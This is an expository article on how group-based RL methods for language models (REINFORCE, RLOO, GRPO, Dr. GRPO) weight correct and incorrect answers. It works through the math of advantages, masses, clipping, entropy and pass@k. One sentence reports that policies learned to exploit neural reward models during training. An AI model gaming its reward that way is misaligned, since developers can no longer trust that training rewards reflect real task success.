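# Correct and incorrect samples in group-based policy optimisation: how RL with verifiable rewards uses wrong answers

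## How a group of graded answers becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt correct or incorrect, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less so. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. In its recipe, a checking function replaces the reward model, the neural network that earlier methods trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

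After the answers are graded, a short calculation turns each grade into a signed weight. These weights determine how strongly correct and incorrect answers affect the parameter update. Common methods such as RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in how they calculate them.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and the G rollouts for the same prompt form a group. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used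 groups of 8 rollouts, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64.

The verifier is the program that marks the answers. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* had the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and checked it by rule against the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The paper avoided neural reward models for these tasks because policies had learned to exploit them in large training runs. A correct rollout typically earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but these values are a convention. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and Zhu and colleagues use +1 and −1. The verifier gives no partial credit, so a rollout that reasons soundly until a slip in the last line gets the same 0 as gibberish, and a lucky guess gets a 1.

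### The REINFORCE update

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability that the policy places on correct answers, and the goal of training is to raise that total. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective does not depend on how this probability is divided among the correct answers, so a policy that always writes the same correct solution gets the same expected reward as one that alternates among twenty.

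Nobody can list every possible answer, so the gradient of that total (the direction in parameter space in which it grows fastest) has to come from samples. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π makes this possible. It turns a sum over all answers into an average over sampled ones:

∇J = average over rollouts y of [ r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward and r(y) is the reward of rollout y. In the REINFORCE update, the trainer samples some rollouts, finds the parameter change that would make each one more probable, multiplies that change by the rollout's reward, and takes a small step along the average. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the update weights every token by the reward of the whole rollout, even tokens in the good steps of a failed solution.

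In this basic form, incorrect rollouts don't affect the update because their weight is zero. They start to affect it once the trainer subtracts a baseline b from every reward, which gives the advantage, r − b. With b = 0.25, a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and an incorrect one has −0.25, so the update now makes the incorrect rollout less likely.

Subtracting a baseline b from each reward leaves the average update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this token by token in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. For whole answers, the baseline's average contribution is b · Σ π ∇log π = b · ∇Σ π = b · ∇1 = 0, because probabilities sum to one.

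Penalising incorrect answers therefore produces the same update as ignoring them, when the update is averaged over enough fresh rollouts. If penalties change the outcome of training, the cause must be the small number of rollouts behind each step, the size of the steps, the reuse of old rollouts, or weights that are not simply a reward minus a baseline.

The baseline reduces noise in the update. Suppose the policy solves a prompt nine times in ten. Without a baseline, nine out of ten rollouts have weight 1, each pushing the policy in a somewhat different direction, and most of this pushing cancels out only over many steps. With b = 0.9, those nine have weight 0.1 and the one failure has weight −0.9. If the rollouts' gradients are about equally long, the noise is roughly proportional to the average squared weight, which falls from 0.9 to 0.09. On a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of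 the time, a baseline of b = 0.25 lowers the average squared weight only from 0.25 to 0.19.

### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

A natural baseline is the policy's expected reward on that prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for tuning language models, estimates this with a value model, a second network usually about as large as the policy. Group-based methods estimate it from the other rollouts. For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage Aᵢ is as follows.

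- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out): Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation): Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / standard deviation of all G rewards
- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"): Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of all G rewards

RLOO leaves out the rollout's own reward to keep the baseline independent of it, as the proof requires. Dr. GRPO breaks that condition, but harmlessly. Write m for the mean of the whole group and bᵢ for the mean of the others. The rewards add up to Gm, and also to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

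rᵢ − m = ((G − 1) / G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ)

The RLOO advantage is therefore the mean-centred reward times G/(G − 1). That factor is the same for every rollout, so a slight change in the learning rate can offset it. Liu and colleagues derive this link, and so does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so Dr. GRPO assigns +0.75 to each correct rollout and −0.25 to each incorrect one. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven rollouts, so a correct rollout gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.857 and an incorrect one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Both values are 8/7 of the Dr. GRPO figures. GRPO divides the Dr. GRPO figures by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

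Whichever formula the trainer uses, each correct rollout in this group weighs three times as much as each incorrect one. There are three times as many incorrect rollouts, so the totals on the two sides match. The balance of individual weights shifts with the number of correct answers:

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect | RLOO, correct | RLOO, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
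| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

The rarer an outcome is within the group, the larger its weight. On a hard prompt, the few correct answers each get a large positive weight, while the many incorrect ones each get a small negative weight. On an easy prompt, a single incorrect answer gets the largest penalty in the table. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the GRPO columns in closed form. If p is the solve rate, the share of the group's rollouts that are correct, then a correct rollout gets √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). When the eight rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, there is nothing to compare, so every advantage is zero.

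The GRPO values above assume a standard deviation that divides by G; dividing by G − 1 instead would give +1.62 and −0.54 for the group with two correct answers. Some researchers run REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no group baseline. Each correct rollout then has a weight of +1 and each incorrect one −1, regardless of the prompt's difficulty, so in the same group the six incorrect rollouts have more total weight than the two correct ones.

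Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the training optimises. The standard deviation is largest for an evenly split group (0.5) and shrinks as the answers become mostly correct or mostly wrong (0.33 with one correct answer in eight), so the division raises the weight of very hard and very easy prompts relative to other prompts. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. According to Bay and Yearick, the exact effect for large groups is that GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of the gradient of p, the probability of a correct answer.

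GRPO in its original form also divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. In the group with two correct answers, an incorrect rollout of 500 tokens receives a penalty of about 0.00115 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens receives a tenth of that. The update therefore favours longer answers among the incorrect ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both methods. Under GRPO, the answers kept growing even after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter incorrect answers on the test benchmarks. The length division is the more likely cause, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two divisions because both were removed at once.

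### Where the methods came from

REINFORCE is the oldest piece. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1992 paper by Williams. Researchers usually cite *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) for the leave-one-out baseline, but the same three researchers later credited the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016) in their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020).

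Researchers first applied both group-based methods, RLOO and GRPO, to language models in February 2024, using learned reward models rather than verifiers. Ahmadian and colleagues used RLOO to tune models to human preferences. They argued that pre-trained models start out good enough not to need PPO's safeguards against noisy updates, and in their tests even plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to avoid the extra computation of a value model. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

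*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checking at scale in January 2025. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without training on worked examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Dr. GRPO followed two months later. In 2026, Bay and Yearick still describe GRPO as the workhorse of the field.

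### The importance ratio and clipping

The REINFORCE formula assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers produce a large batch and take several update steps on it. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the batch was 8,192 rollouts, split into 16 parts with one step for each. By the last part, the policy was 15 steps past the one that generated the rollouts.

The importance ratio corrects for the mismatch. For each token it is

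ρ = π(token | prompt and preceding tokens) / π_old(token | prompt and preceding tokens)

where π_old is the policy that produced the rollout. The trainer multiplies the advantage by ρ, so a token that has become twice as probable since sampling counts double. On the first step ρ is 1 everywhere.

Large ratios make for erratic updates, and clipping limits them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximise, in place of ρA, the quantity

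min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the opposite direction to the one the advantage favours, so training can still correct the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, where a random policy scores 0.

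Whether language models need clipping depends on how far the policy moves between sampling and update. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in their preference training and that removing it made no real difference, which they took as a sign that their policies changed slowly. In contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a low ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one risked instability. The first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 used ε = 10, fifty times the usual value.

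Published versions of GRPO also differ in what the ratio covers. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* has one ratio per token, while *DeepSeek-R1* and Lochab and colleagues use a single ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1 percent more probable, each token's ratio is 1.001, well below a limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the whole answer is about 2.7.

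Both DeepSeek objectives also penalise the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. Liu and colleagues leave this penalty out. They argue that it exists to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier's accuracy is not limited to such a region.

### Entropy and pass@k

The average reward shows only how often the policy succeeds, so researchers use two other measures to check whether it still uses different approaches.

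Entropy is the first, and it describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At one position in an answer it is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

A policy that gives two tokens equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 at that position; one that gives 99 percent to one token and 1 percent to another has an entropy of 0.06. Training reports usually plot the average over many positions. Gu and colleagues describe a common failure called entropy collapse, in which this average drops sharply early in training and the policy settles on a narrow set of solutions. Entropy is only a proxy for variety because, as Lochab and colleagues note, a policy can stay uncertain about individual tokens, such as choices of wording, while its answers converge on a few solutions.

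Pass@k measures the outcome directly. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy figure, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible k-answer draws that contain no correct answer. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible draws contain only incorrect answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Treating 2/8 as the true success probability would instead give 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this second estimate is biased and comes out too low on average.

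The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8 percent of their test problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Zhu and colleagues interpret pass@1 as a measure of how reliably a model uses what it can already do, and pass@k at large k as a measure of how widely it explores. Two policies with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k. Given two problems, one policy might solve each half the time, while another might always solve the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but at k = 8 the first policy reaches 99.6 percent and the second is still at 50. The sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, also affects the result. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, so a comparison at a single temperature can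 favour small or large k.

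## Separating the update into a part from correct answers and a part from incorrect ones

In the group with two correct answers out of eight, each correct rollout weighs three times as much as each incorrect one, but the two sides have the same total weight. Whether the update leans towards one side therefore depends on whether one compares individual rollouts or totals. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares totals. It adapts a decomposition from *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) to put 28 weighting schemes into one table.

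### Positive and negative mass

When the reward is only a mark of correct or incorrect, every correct rollout in a group usually gets the same weight, w₊, and every incorrect rollout gets the same penalty, −w₋. The update for the prompt is the average of weight times gradient over the group. Collecting the correct and the incorrect terms gives

update = m₊ · g₊ − m₋ · g₋, where m₊ = p · w₊ and m₋ = q · w₋

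Here g₊ is the mean of ∇log π over the correct rollouts, and g₋ is the mean over the incorrect ones. As before, p is the share of correct rollouts, and q = 1 − p. The positive mass m₊ and the negative mass m₋ are the total weights on the correct and incorrect rollouts, each divided by the group size G. Decugis and colleagues call a method sign-balanced if the two masses are equal and sign-biased if they differ.

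Dr. GRPO gives a correct rollout the weight 1 − p = q and an incorrect one the weight −p, so the correct and incorrect masses are both pq. They are equal because subtracting the group mean from each reward makes the advantages sum to zero. Multiplying all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor keeps the masses equal. GRPO multiplies the advantages by 1/√(pq), so both masses become √(pq).

The last two columns give the masses for the group with two correct answers out of eight:

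| Method | m₊ | m₋ | m₊ at 2 of 8 | m₋ at 2 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | √(pq) | √(pq) | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| Dr. GRPO | pq | pq | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| RLOO | pq · G/(G − 1) | pq · G/(G − 1) | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | p | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | p | q | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +λ and −1, λ = 0.1 | λp | q | 0.025 | 0.750 |
| Asymmetric GRPO, δ = 0.5 | pq | pq/δ | 0.188 | 0.375 |

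Zhu and colleagues proposed the version with λ, which keeps the full penalty for incorrect answers and shrinks the reward for correct ones. Decugis and colleagues designed asymmetric GRPO as a test case. It uses Dr. GRPO's advantages but divides the negative ones by δ, so a δ below 1 strengthens the penalties.

Plain REINFORCE needs two rows because its negative mass depends on the reward the trainer assigns to an incorrect answer. Decugis and colleagues state rewards of 1 and 0 but list masses of p and q, which are the masses for rewards of +1 and −1.

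### What "more weight on incorrect answers" can mean

The phrase may refer to single rollouts. When seven of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives the one failure a weight of −2.65 and each success +0.38, so the failure weighs seven times as much as each success. The correct and incorrect parts still have a mass of 0.33 each. In any sign-balanced method, this ratio of weights equals p/q, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, so it reflects the solve rate rather than a decision to stress failures.

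The weight on incorrect answers may also refer to their total negative mass. REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 has three times as much negative mass as positive mass when two of eight answers are correct, and seven times as much positive mass as negative when seven are. The same rule therefore puts more weight on penalties for hard prompts and on rewards for easy ones. If the positive part is multiplied by λ = 0.1, the negative mass is larger until the solve rate passes 91 percent.

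Finally, a method can change how much of the total penalty comes from each prompt. Switching from Dr. GRPO to GRPO keeps the two masses equal for every prompt, but it doubles them for an evenly split group and triples them for a group with one correct answer in eight. Hard prompts produce mostly incorrect rollouts, as in the second group, so their failures gain influence over the policy relative to failures in evenly split groups.

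The overall scale of the weights is a separate factor. Under plain gradient ascent, doubling every weight on every prompt has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Published methods often change the scale along with the other factors. Decugis and colleagues give the example of a pass@8 weighting that rewards a correct rollout only if it is the sole success among eight. This moves weight towards hard prompts, removes the negative mass, and makes most updates zero, including the one for the group with two correct answers. If such a method beats or loses to GRPO, the result alone can't show which change was responsible.

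To remove the effect of scale, Decugis and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate according to its largest advantage. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the learning rate for the pass@8 weighting was about 27 times that for mean-centred GRPO. Whether this makes the comparison fair depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, so a constant factor on all the sample weights mostly cancels out. Under Adam, raising the learning rate to make up for small sample weights would therefore lengthen the steps instead of equalising them.

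### Why rewards and penalties should have the same effect

For a single prompt, the balance between the two masses should not affect the direction of the update at all, provided that the rollouts come from the current policy and that one averages over enough of them. The reason is the fact that made baselines harmless: the average of ∇log π over the policy's own answers is zero. A share p of that average comes from correct answers and a share q from incorrect ones, so

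p · g₊ + q · g₋ = 0, and therefore p · g₊ = −q · g₋

In this equation, p is the policy's true probability of a correct answer, and g₊ and g₋ are averages over all possible answers. The left side, p · g₊, also equals ∇p, the direction in which the solve rate grows fastest.

A small example shows the two sides agreeing. Suppose the policy chooses among three answers by means of three adjustable scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. It gives the correct answer 25 percent and the two incorrect ones 45 and 30 percent. For such a policy, the gradient of an answer's log-probability is one minus its probability for its own score, and minus the other answers' probabilities for theirs. The expected changes to the three scores are

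- rewarding correct answers: 0.25 × (0.75, −0.45, −0.30) = (+0.1875, −0.1125, −0.075)
- penalising incorrect answers: −0.75 × (−0.25, +0.15, +0.10) = (+0.1875, −0.1125, −0.075)

Trainers who only reward successes and trainers who only penalise failures would, on average, move this policy in exactly the same way.

Substituting g₊ = ∇p/p and g₋ = −∇p/q into the split gives the expected update for any pair of masses:

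expected update = (m₊/p + m₋/q) · ∇p

Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove this for large groups. They write the bracket as F′(p), the slope of a function F of the solve rate p, because training with these masses amounts to gradient ascent on F(p) instead of p. The bracket is 1 for REINFORCE with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and also with rewards of 0 and −1. It is 2 with rewards of +1 and −1, and 1 + λ with Zhu and colleagues' weighting.

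None of those four values depends on p, so the equivalence extends from one prompt to the whole training set. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 shortens the expected step from 2 to 1.1 times the ordinary gradient without changing its direction.

The same identity casts doubt on one explanation of entropy collapse. Decugis and colleagues derive a formula for the change in entropy after a step, which includes a term proportional to (m₊ − m₋) times the current entropy. They interpret this term as the specific effect of unequal masses. But adding a constant to every advantage changes m₊ − m₋ without changing the expected on-policy update, so a correct formula for the effect of that update can't depend on the difference alone. The term enters their proof when they replace a product of two gradients with a simple average over answers. As written, the term also implies that surplus positive mass raises entropy,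 whereas they say it speeds up the collapse. The formula therefore doesn't explain the entropy they measured in training.

### What can still make them differ

Real groups are small, so each update is noisy. In the three-answer example, a step that penalises only a sampled copy of the 45-percent answer changes the scores by (+0.25, −0.55, +0.30). This raises the score of the other incorrect answer, an effect that cancels only when averaged over many samples. The noise also differs between training on successes alone and training on failures alone. Measured by the average squared weight, as for the baseline, it is 0.25 for successes and 0.75 for failures at a solve rate of 25 percent, and 0.9 and 0.1 at 90 percent. Training on the rarer outcome is less noisy, but subtracting the group mean gives less noise than either.

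Small groups don't change the direction of the average update, however. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove this for any group size, as long as a rollout's weight depends only on its own correctness and on how many of the other rollouts are correct. When s of the other rollouts are correct, let b be the weight if this rollout is correct and a the weight if it is incorrect. Averaging over the answers the policy might give produces b · ∇p + a · ∇q, where p and q are the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. This equals (b − a) · ∇p because p and q add up to one. Averaging over s changes only the coefficient of ∇p. Noise can still lead two training runs to different policies, since each step starts from where the previous one ended.

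Reusing a batch for several updates breaks the identity. After the first step, the rollouts come from an older policy, and the average of ∇log π over them is no longer zero. Suppose the correct answer in the three-answer example has since risen to 40 percent and the incorrect ones have fallen in proportion. Without an importance ratio, penalising the old failures now produces a step twice as large as rewarding the old successes, and even the choice of baseline affects the expected update. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* why the ratio only partly fixes this. Only the ratio for the whole answer is exact, but it becomes unstable for long answers. The per-token ratios that trainers usually apply instead leave the gradient biased.

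Yao and colleagues also derive the mean-centred update without assuming fresh rollouts. They start from a loss that compares pairs of answers and encourages larger probability gains for answers with larger rewards. A single gradient step on that loss gives this update. But they warn that the step may not move towards the best policy if the sampled answers are poorly chosen or unbalanced.

Clipping adds a difference between the two parts, because it removes the gradient from a rewarded token once its probability ratio rises above the upper limit, and from a penalised token once its ratio falls below the lower limit. Clipping has no effect on the first step after sampling, so Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. They call their formula a proxy when a trainer takes several steps per batch.

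Adam and length normalisation can also make the two updates differ, even on fresh rollouts. Adam divides by gradient size, which depends on the noise as well as the mean, so two updates with equal averages can produce different steps. The original GRPO divides by answer length, which gives incorrect answers unequal weights, so their penalties no longer add up to a multiple of ∇p.

### Weights that change with the solve rate

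A difference also remains in expectation when the bracket m₊/p + m₋/q depends on p. Each prompt still moves towards a higher solve rate, but some prompts count for more. The prompts share one set of parameters, so this can change the direction of the combined update. For large groups, the multipliers on ∇p are:

| Method | Multiplier | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
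| REINFORCE, rewards +λ and −1, λ = 0.1 | 1 + λ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(pq) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Skew-R | √(q/p) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| MaxRL | 1/p | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Asymmetric GRPO, δ = 0.5 | q + p/δ | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues use the name Skew-R for GRPO with every advantage multiplied by q, which gives less weight to prompts the policy already solves. MaxRL, another scheme in Decugis and colleagues' table, divides the mean-centred reward by the solve rate.

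In Asymmetric GRPO, lowering δ changes the balance between positive and negative updates and also, in expectation, how much weight easy and hard prompts get. Decugis and colleagues treat these as independent design choices and vary δ to study the first. At δ = 0.5, a prompt with a solve rate of 90 percent gets 1.7 times the multiplier of one at 10 percent, so a run with stronger penalties also puts more emphasis on easy prompts. Zhu and colleagues' λ avoids this because its multiplier is the same for every prompt.

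Conversely, methods with very different masses can have the same objective. MaxRL gives correct and incorrect rollouts equal mass, q each. Davis and Recht analyse a form of rejection sampling that averages the gradients of the correct rollouts and discards the incorrect ones, which makes the masses 1 and 0. In large groups, both methods have a multiplier of 1/p, so the objective of both is log p.

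Finite groups reduce some of these multipliers. In large groups, GRPO's multiplier for a prompt with a 5 percent solve rate is 2.3 times its multiplier for a prompt with a 50 percent solve rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, the harder prompt receives on average only 54 percent of its large-group update, while the easier one receives 93 percent. This lowers the ratio between the multipliers to about 1.3. The main reason is that two-thirds of the groups on the harder prompt contain no correct answer and so provide no learning signal.

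It is not yet clear how much this reweighting matters. Davis and Recht point out that with a single question, maximising any increasing function of p is equivalent to maximising p itself. The optimum is also the same for all these functions if the policy is flexible enough to solve every question perfectly. With many questions and a limited policy, they find the practical effects hard to predict, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues are more hopeful that a well-chosen function could help, for example by keeping the policy from overfitting to easy prompts, but they leave a systematic comparison to future work.

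### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

So far, correct answers have had positive weights and incorrect answers negative ones. This doesn't always hold, even when each answer is simply marked correct or incorrect. One scheme in Decugis and colleagues' table subtracts slightly more than the group mean from each reward. If it subtracts 0.01 more, for instance, each answer in a group of eight correct ones gets an advantage of −0.01.

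Much larger reversals occur when the reward measures several things at once. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, train a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A valid proof earns +1 and an invalid one −1. Two further scores, each between −1 and 1, favour proofs that are short and free of repetition. The three scores have equal weight. An invented group of eight shows what can happen:

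| Rollouts | Correctness | Brevity | Lack of repetition | Total reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, short | +1 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +2.7 | +2.35 |
| 1 correct, long and repetitive | +1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −1.05 |
| 5 incorrect, short | −1 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.35 |
| 1 incorrect, long and repetitive | −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −3.05 |

The update makes a valid proof less likely and five failed attempts more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change the sizes of these weights but not their signs. A correct proof can get a negative advantage even when the correct proofs' average reward is above the group mean. Here that average is 1.0 and the group mean is 0.35, and one correct proof still has a negative advantage. Yan and colleagues argue that a correct proof gets a negative advantage exactly when the correct proofs' average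 is below the group mean, but that condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The calculation correctly follows the reward, which lets brevity outweigh correctness. However, "negative mass" could now mean either the weight on incorrect answers or the weight on answers with negative advantages. These differ in this group because about a quarter of the weight on negative advantages falls on a correct proof. The simple formula with two mean gradients also fails, because rollouts on the same side no longer share one weight. The results for m₊ and m₋ above therefore apply only where correctness alone sets the weight.

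Yan and colleagues fix this by basing the sign only on the verifier's verdict. Within each group, they rescale the combined score for brevity and repetition to a value S between 0 and 1. A correct proof then gets +S and an incorrect one gets −(1 − S). In the invented group, the short correct proof gets +1, the long incorrect one gets −1, and the other six get 0. Once the share of valid proofs passes a set threshold, the method returns to the usual comparison with the group mean, so the sign can again disagree with the verdict.

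They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter prover, averaging over ten training runs. With correctness as the only reward, GRPO solved 27 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Adding the two other scores in the ordinary way shortened the proofs but lowered the count to 24. When the verifier fixed the sign, the model solved 31, and its proofs were still somewhat shorter than under the correctness-only reward. Part of the gain could come from harder training problems, because 30 percent of the problems in the last setup were especially hard, against 20 percent in the two GRPO setups.

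## What penalising an answer does to token probabilities

The positive and negative masses set how strongly an update reinforces correct answers and penalises incorrect ones. The update's effect also depends on how the policy distributes probability over the possible next tokens. A penalty lowers the probability of the sampled token, and because probabilities sum to one, other tokens must gain. The policy becomes more varied or more concentrated depending on which tokens gain.

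### The update for one sampled token

At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

Suppose the policy sampled token a in a rollout with advantage A. The logarithm of its probability is z_a minus the logarithm of the sum, and differentiating it gives the same gradient as in the earlier three-answer example. One gradient step of size η on A · log π_a therefore changes the logits by

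- sampled token: Δz_a = ηA(1 − π_a)
- every other token: Δz_v = −ηAπ_v

A reward raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. A penalty does the reverse, raising each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

Zhu and colleagues include an extra factor of π_a in these gradients because they analyse a loss that contains the probability π_a itself. They train on a loss that contains the importance ratio π_a/π_old instead. On the first step after sampling, π_old = π_a, so the gradient of that ratio is ∇π_a/π_a = ∇log π_a, which lacks the extra factor. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the GRPO update without this factor.

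The factor doesn't change the direction of the update at a given position, but it distorts its size. According to the printed formula, a penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.6 by 0.24 and that of a token with probability 0.1 by 0.09. The correct decreases are 0.40 and 0.90. The printed formula therefore makes penalties on unlikely tokens look small, although they are the largest.

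Both versions assume that training can adjust each logit independently. In a real model, all logits depend on shared weights, so an update at one position also changes the logits at others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for simple softmax policies but notes that the equivalent expression for transformers is much more complex. The formulas' predictions therefore need to be checked against training runs.

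### Three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1

Take a position where only three tokens are possible, and apply a step with η = 1, far larger than in real training, so that the changes are visible. Penalising the 0.6 token changes the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Each probability is then multiplied by the exponential of its change, which gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their sum gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The other rows follow in the same way:

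| Update | 0.6 token | 0.3 token | 0.1 token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalise the 0.6 token | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Penalise the 0.1 token | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Reward the 0.6 token | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Reward the 0.1 token | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.08 |

Penalising a likely token raises entropy, and penalising an unlikely one lowers it. The common claim that negative samples preserve entropy is therefore true only for some tokens.

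The third row also contains a surprise. The penalty on the 0.1 token raised the logit of the 0.3 token, yet that token's probability fell from 0.30 to 0.26, because the logit of the 0.6 token rose by more. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, give the general rule. For a small step, an unsampled token i changes by

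Δπ_i = ηAπ_i(C − π_a − π_i), where C = Σπ_v²

After a penalty, token i becomes more likely only if its probability and the sampled token's add up to more than C, which is 0.46 here. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 0.40, so penalising either of those tokens also lowers the other's probability.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive the matching rule for entropy. They work with surprisal, −ln π, which is large for unlikely tokens and whose average is the entropy H. For a small step, entropy changes at the rate

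dH/dη = −A · Φ(π_a), where Φ(π) = π(ln π + H) − Σπ_v²(ln π_v + H)

Φ is positive when a token's probability is above a threshold and negative when it is below. In the example, the threshold is about 0.50, and the three tokens have Φ values of 0.134, −0.190 and −0.238. With A = −1, penalising a token changes entropy at a rate equal to its Φ value.

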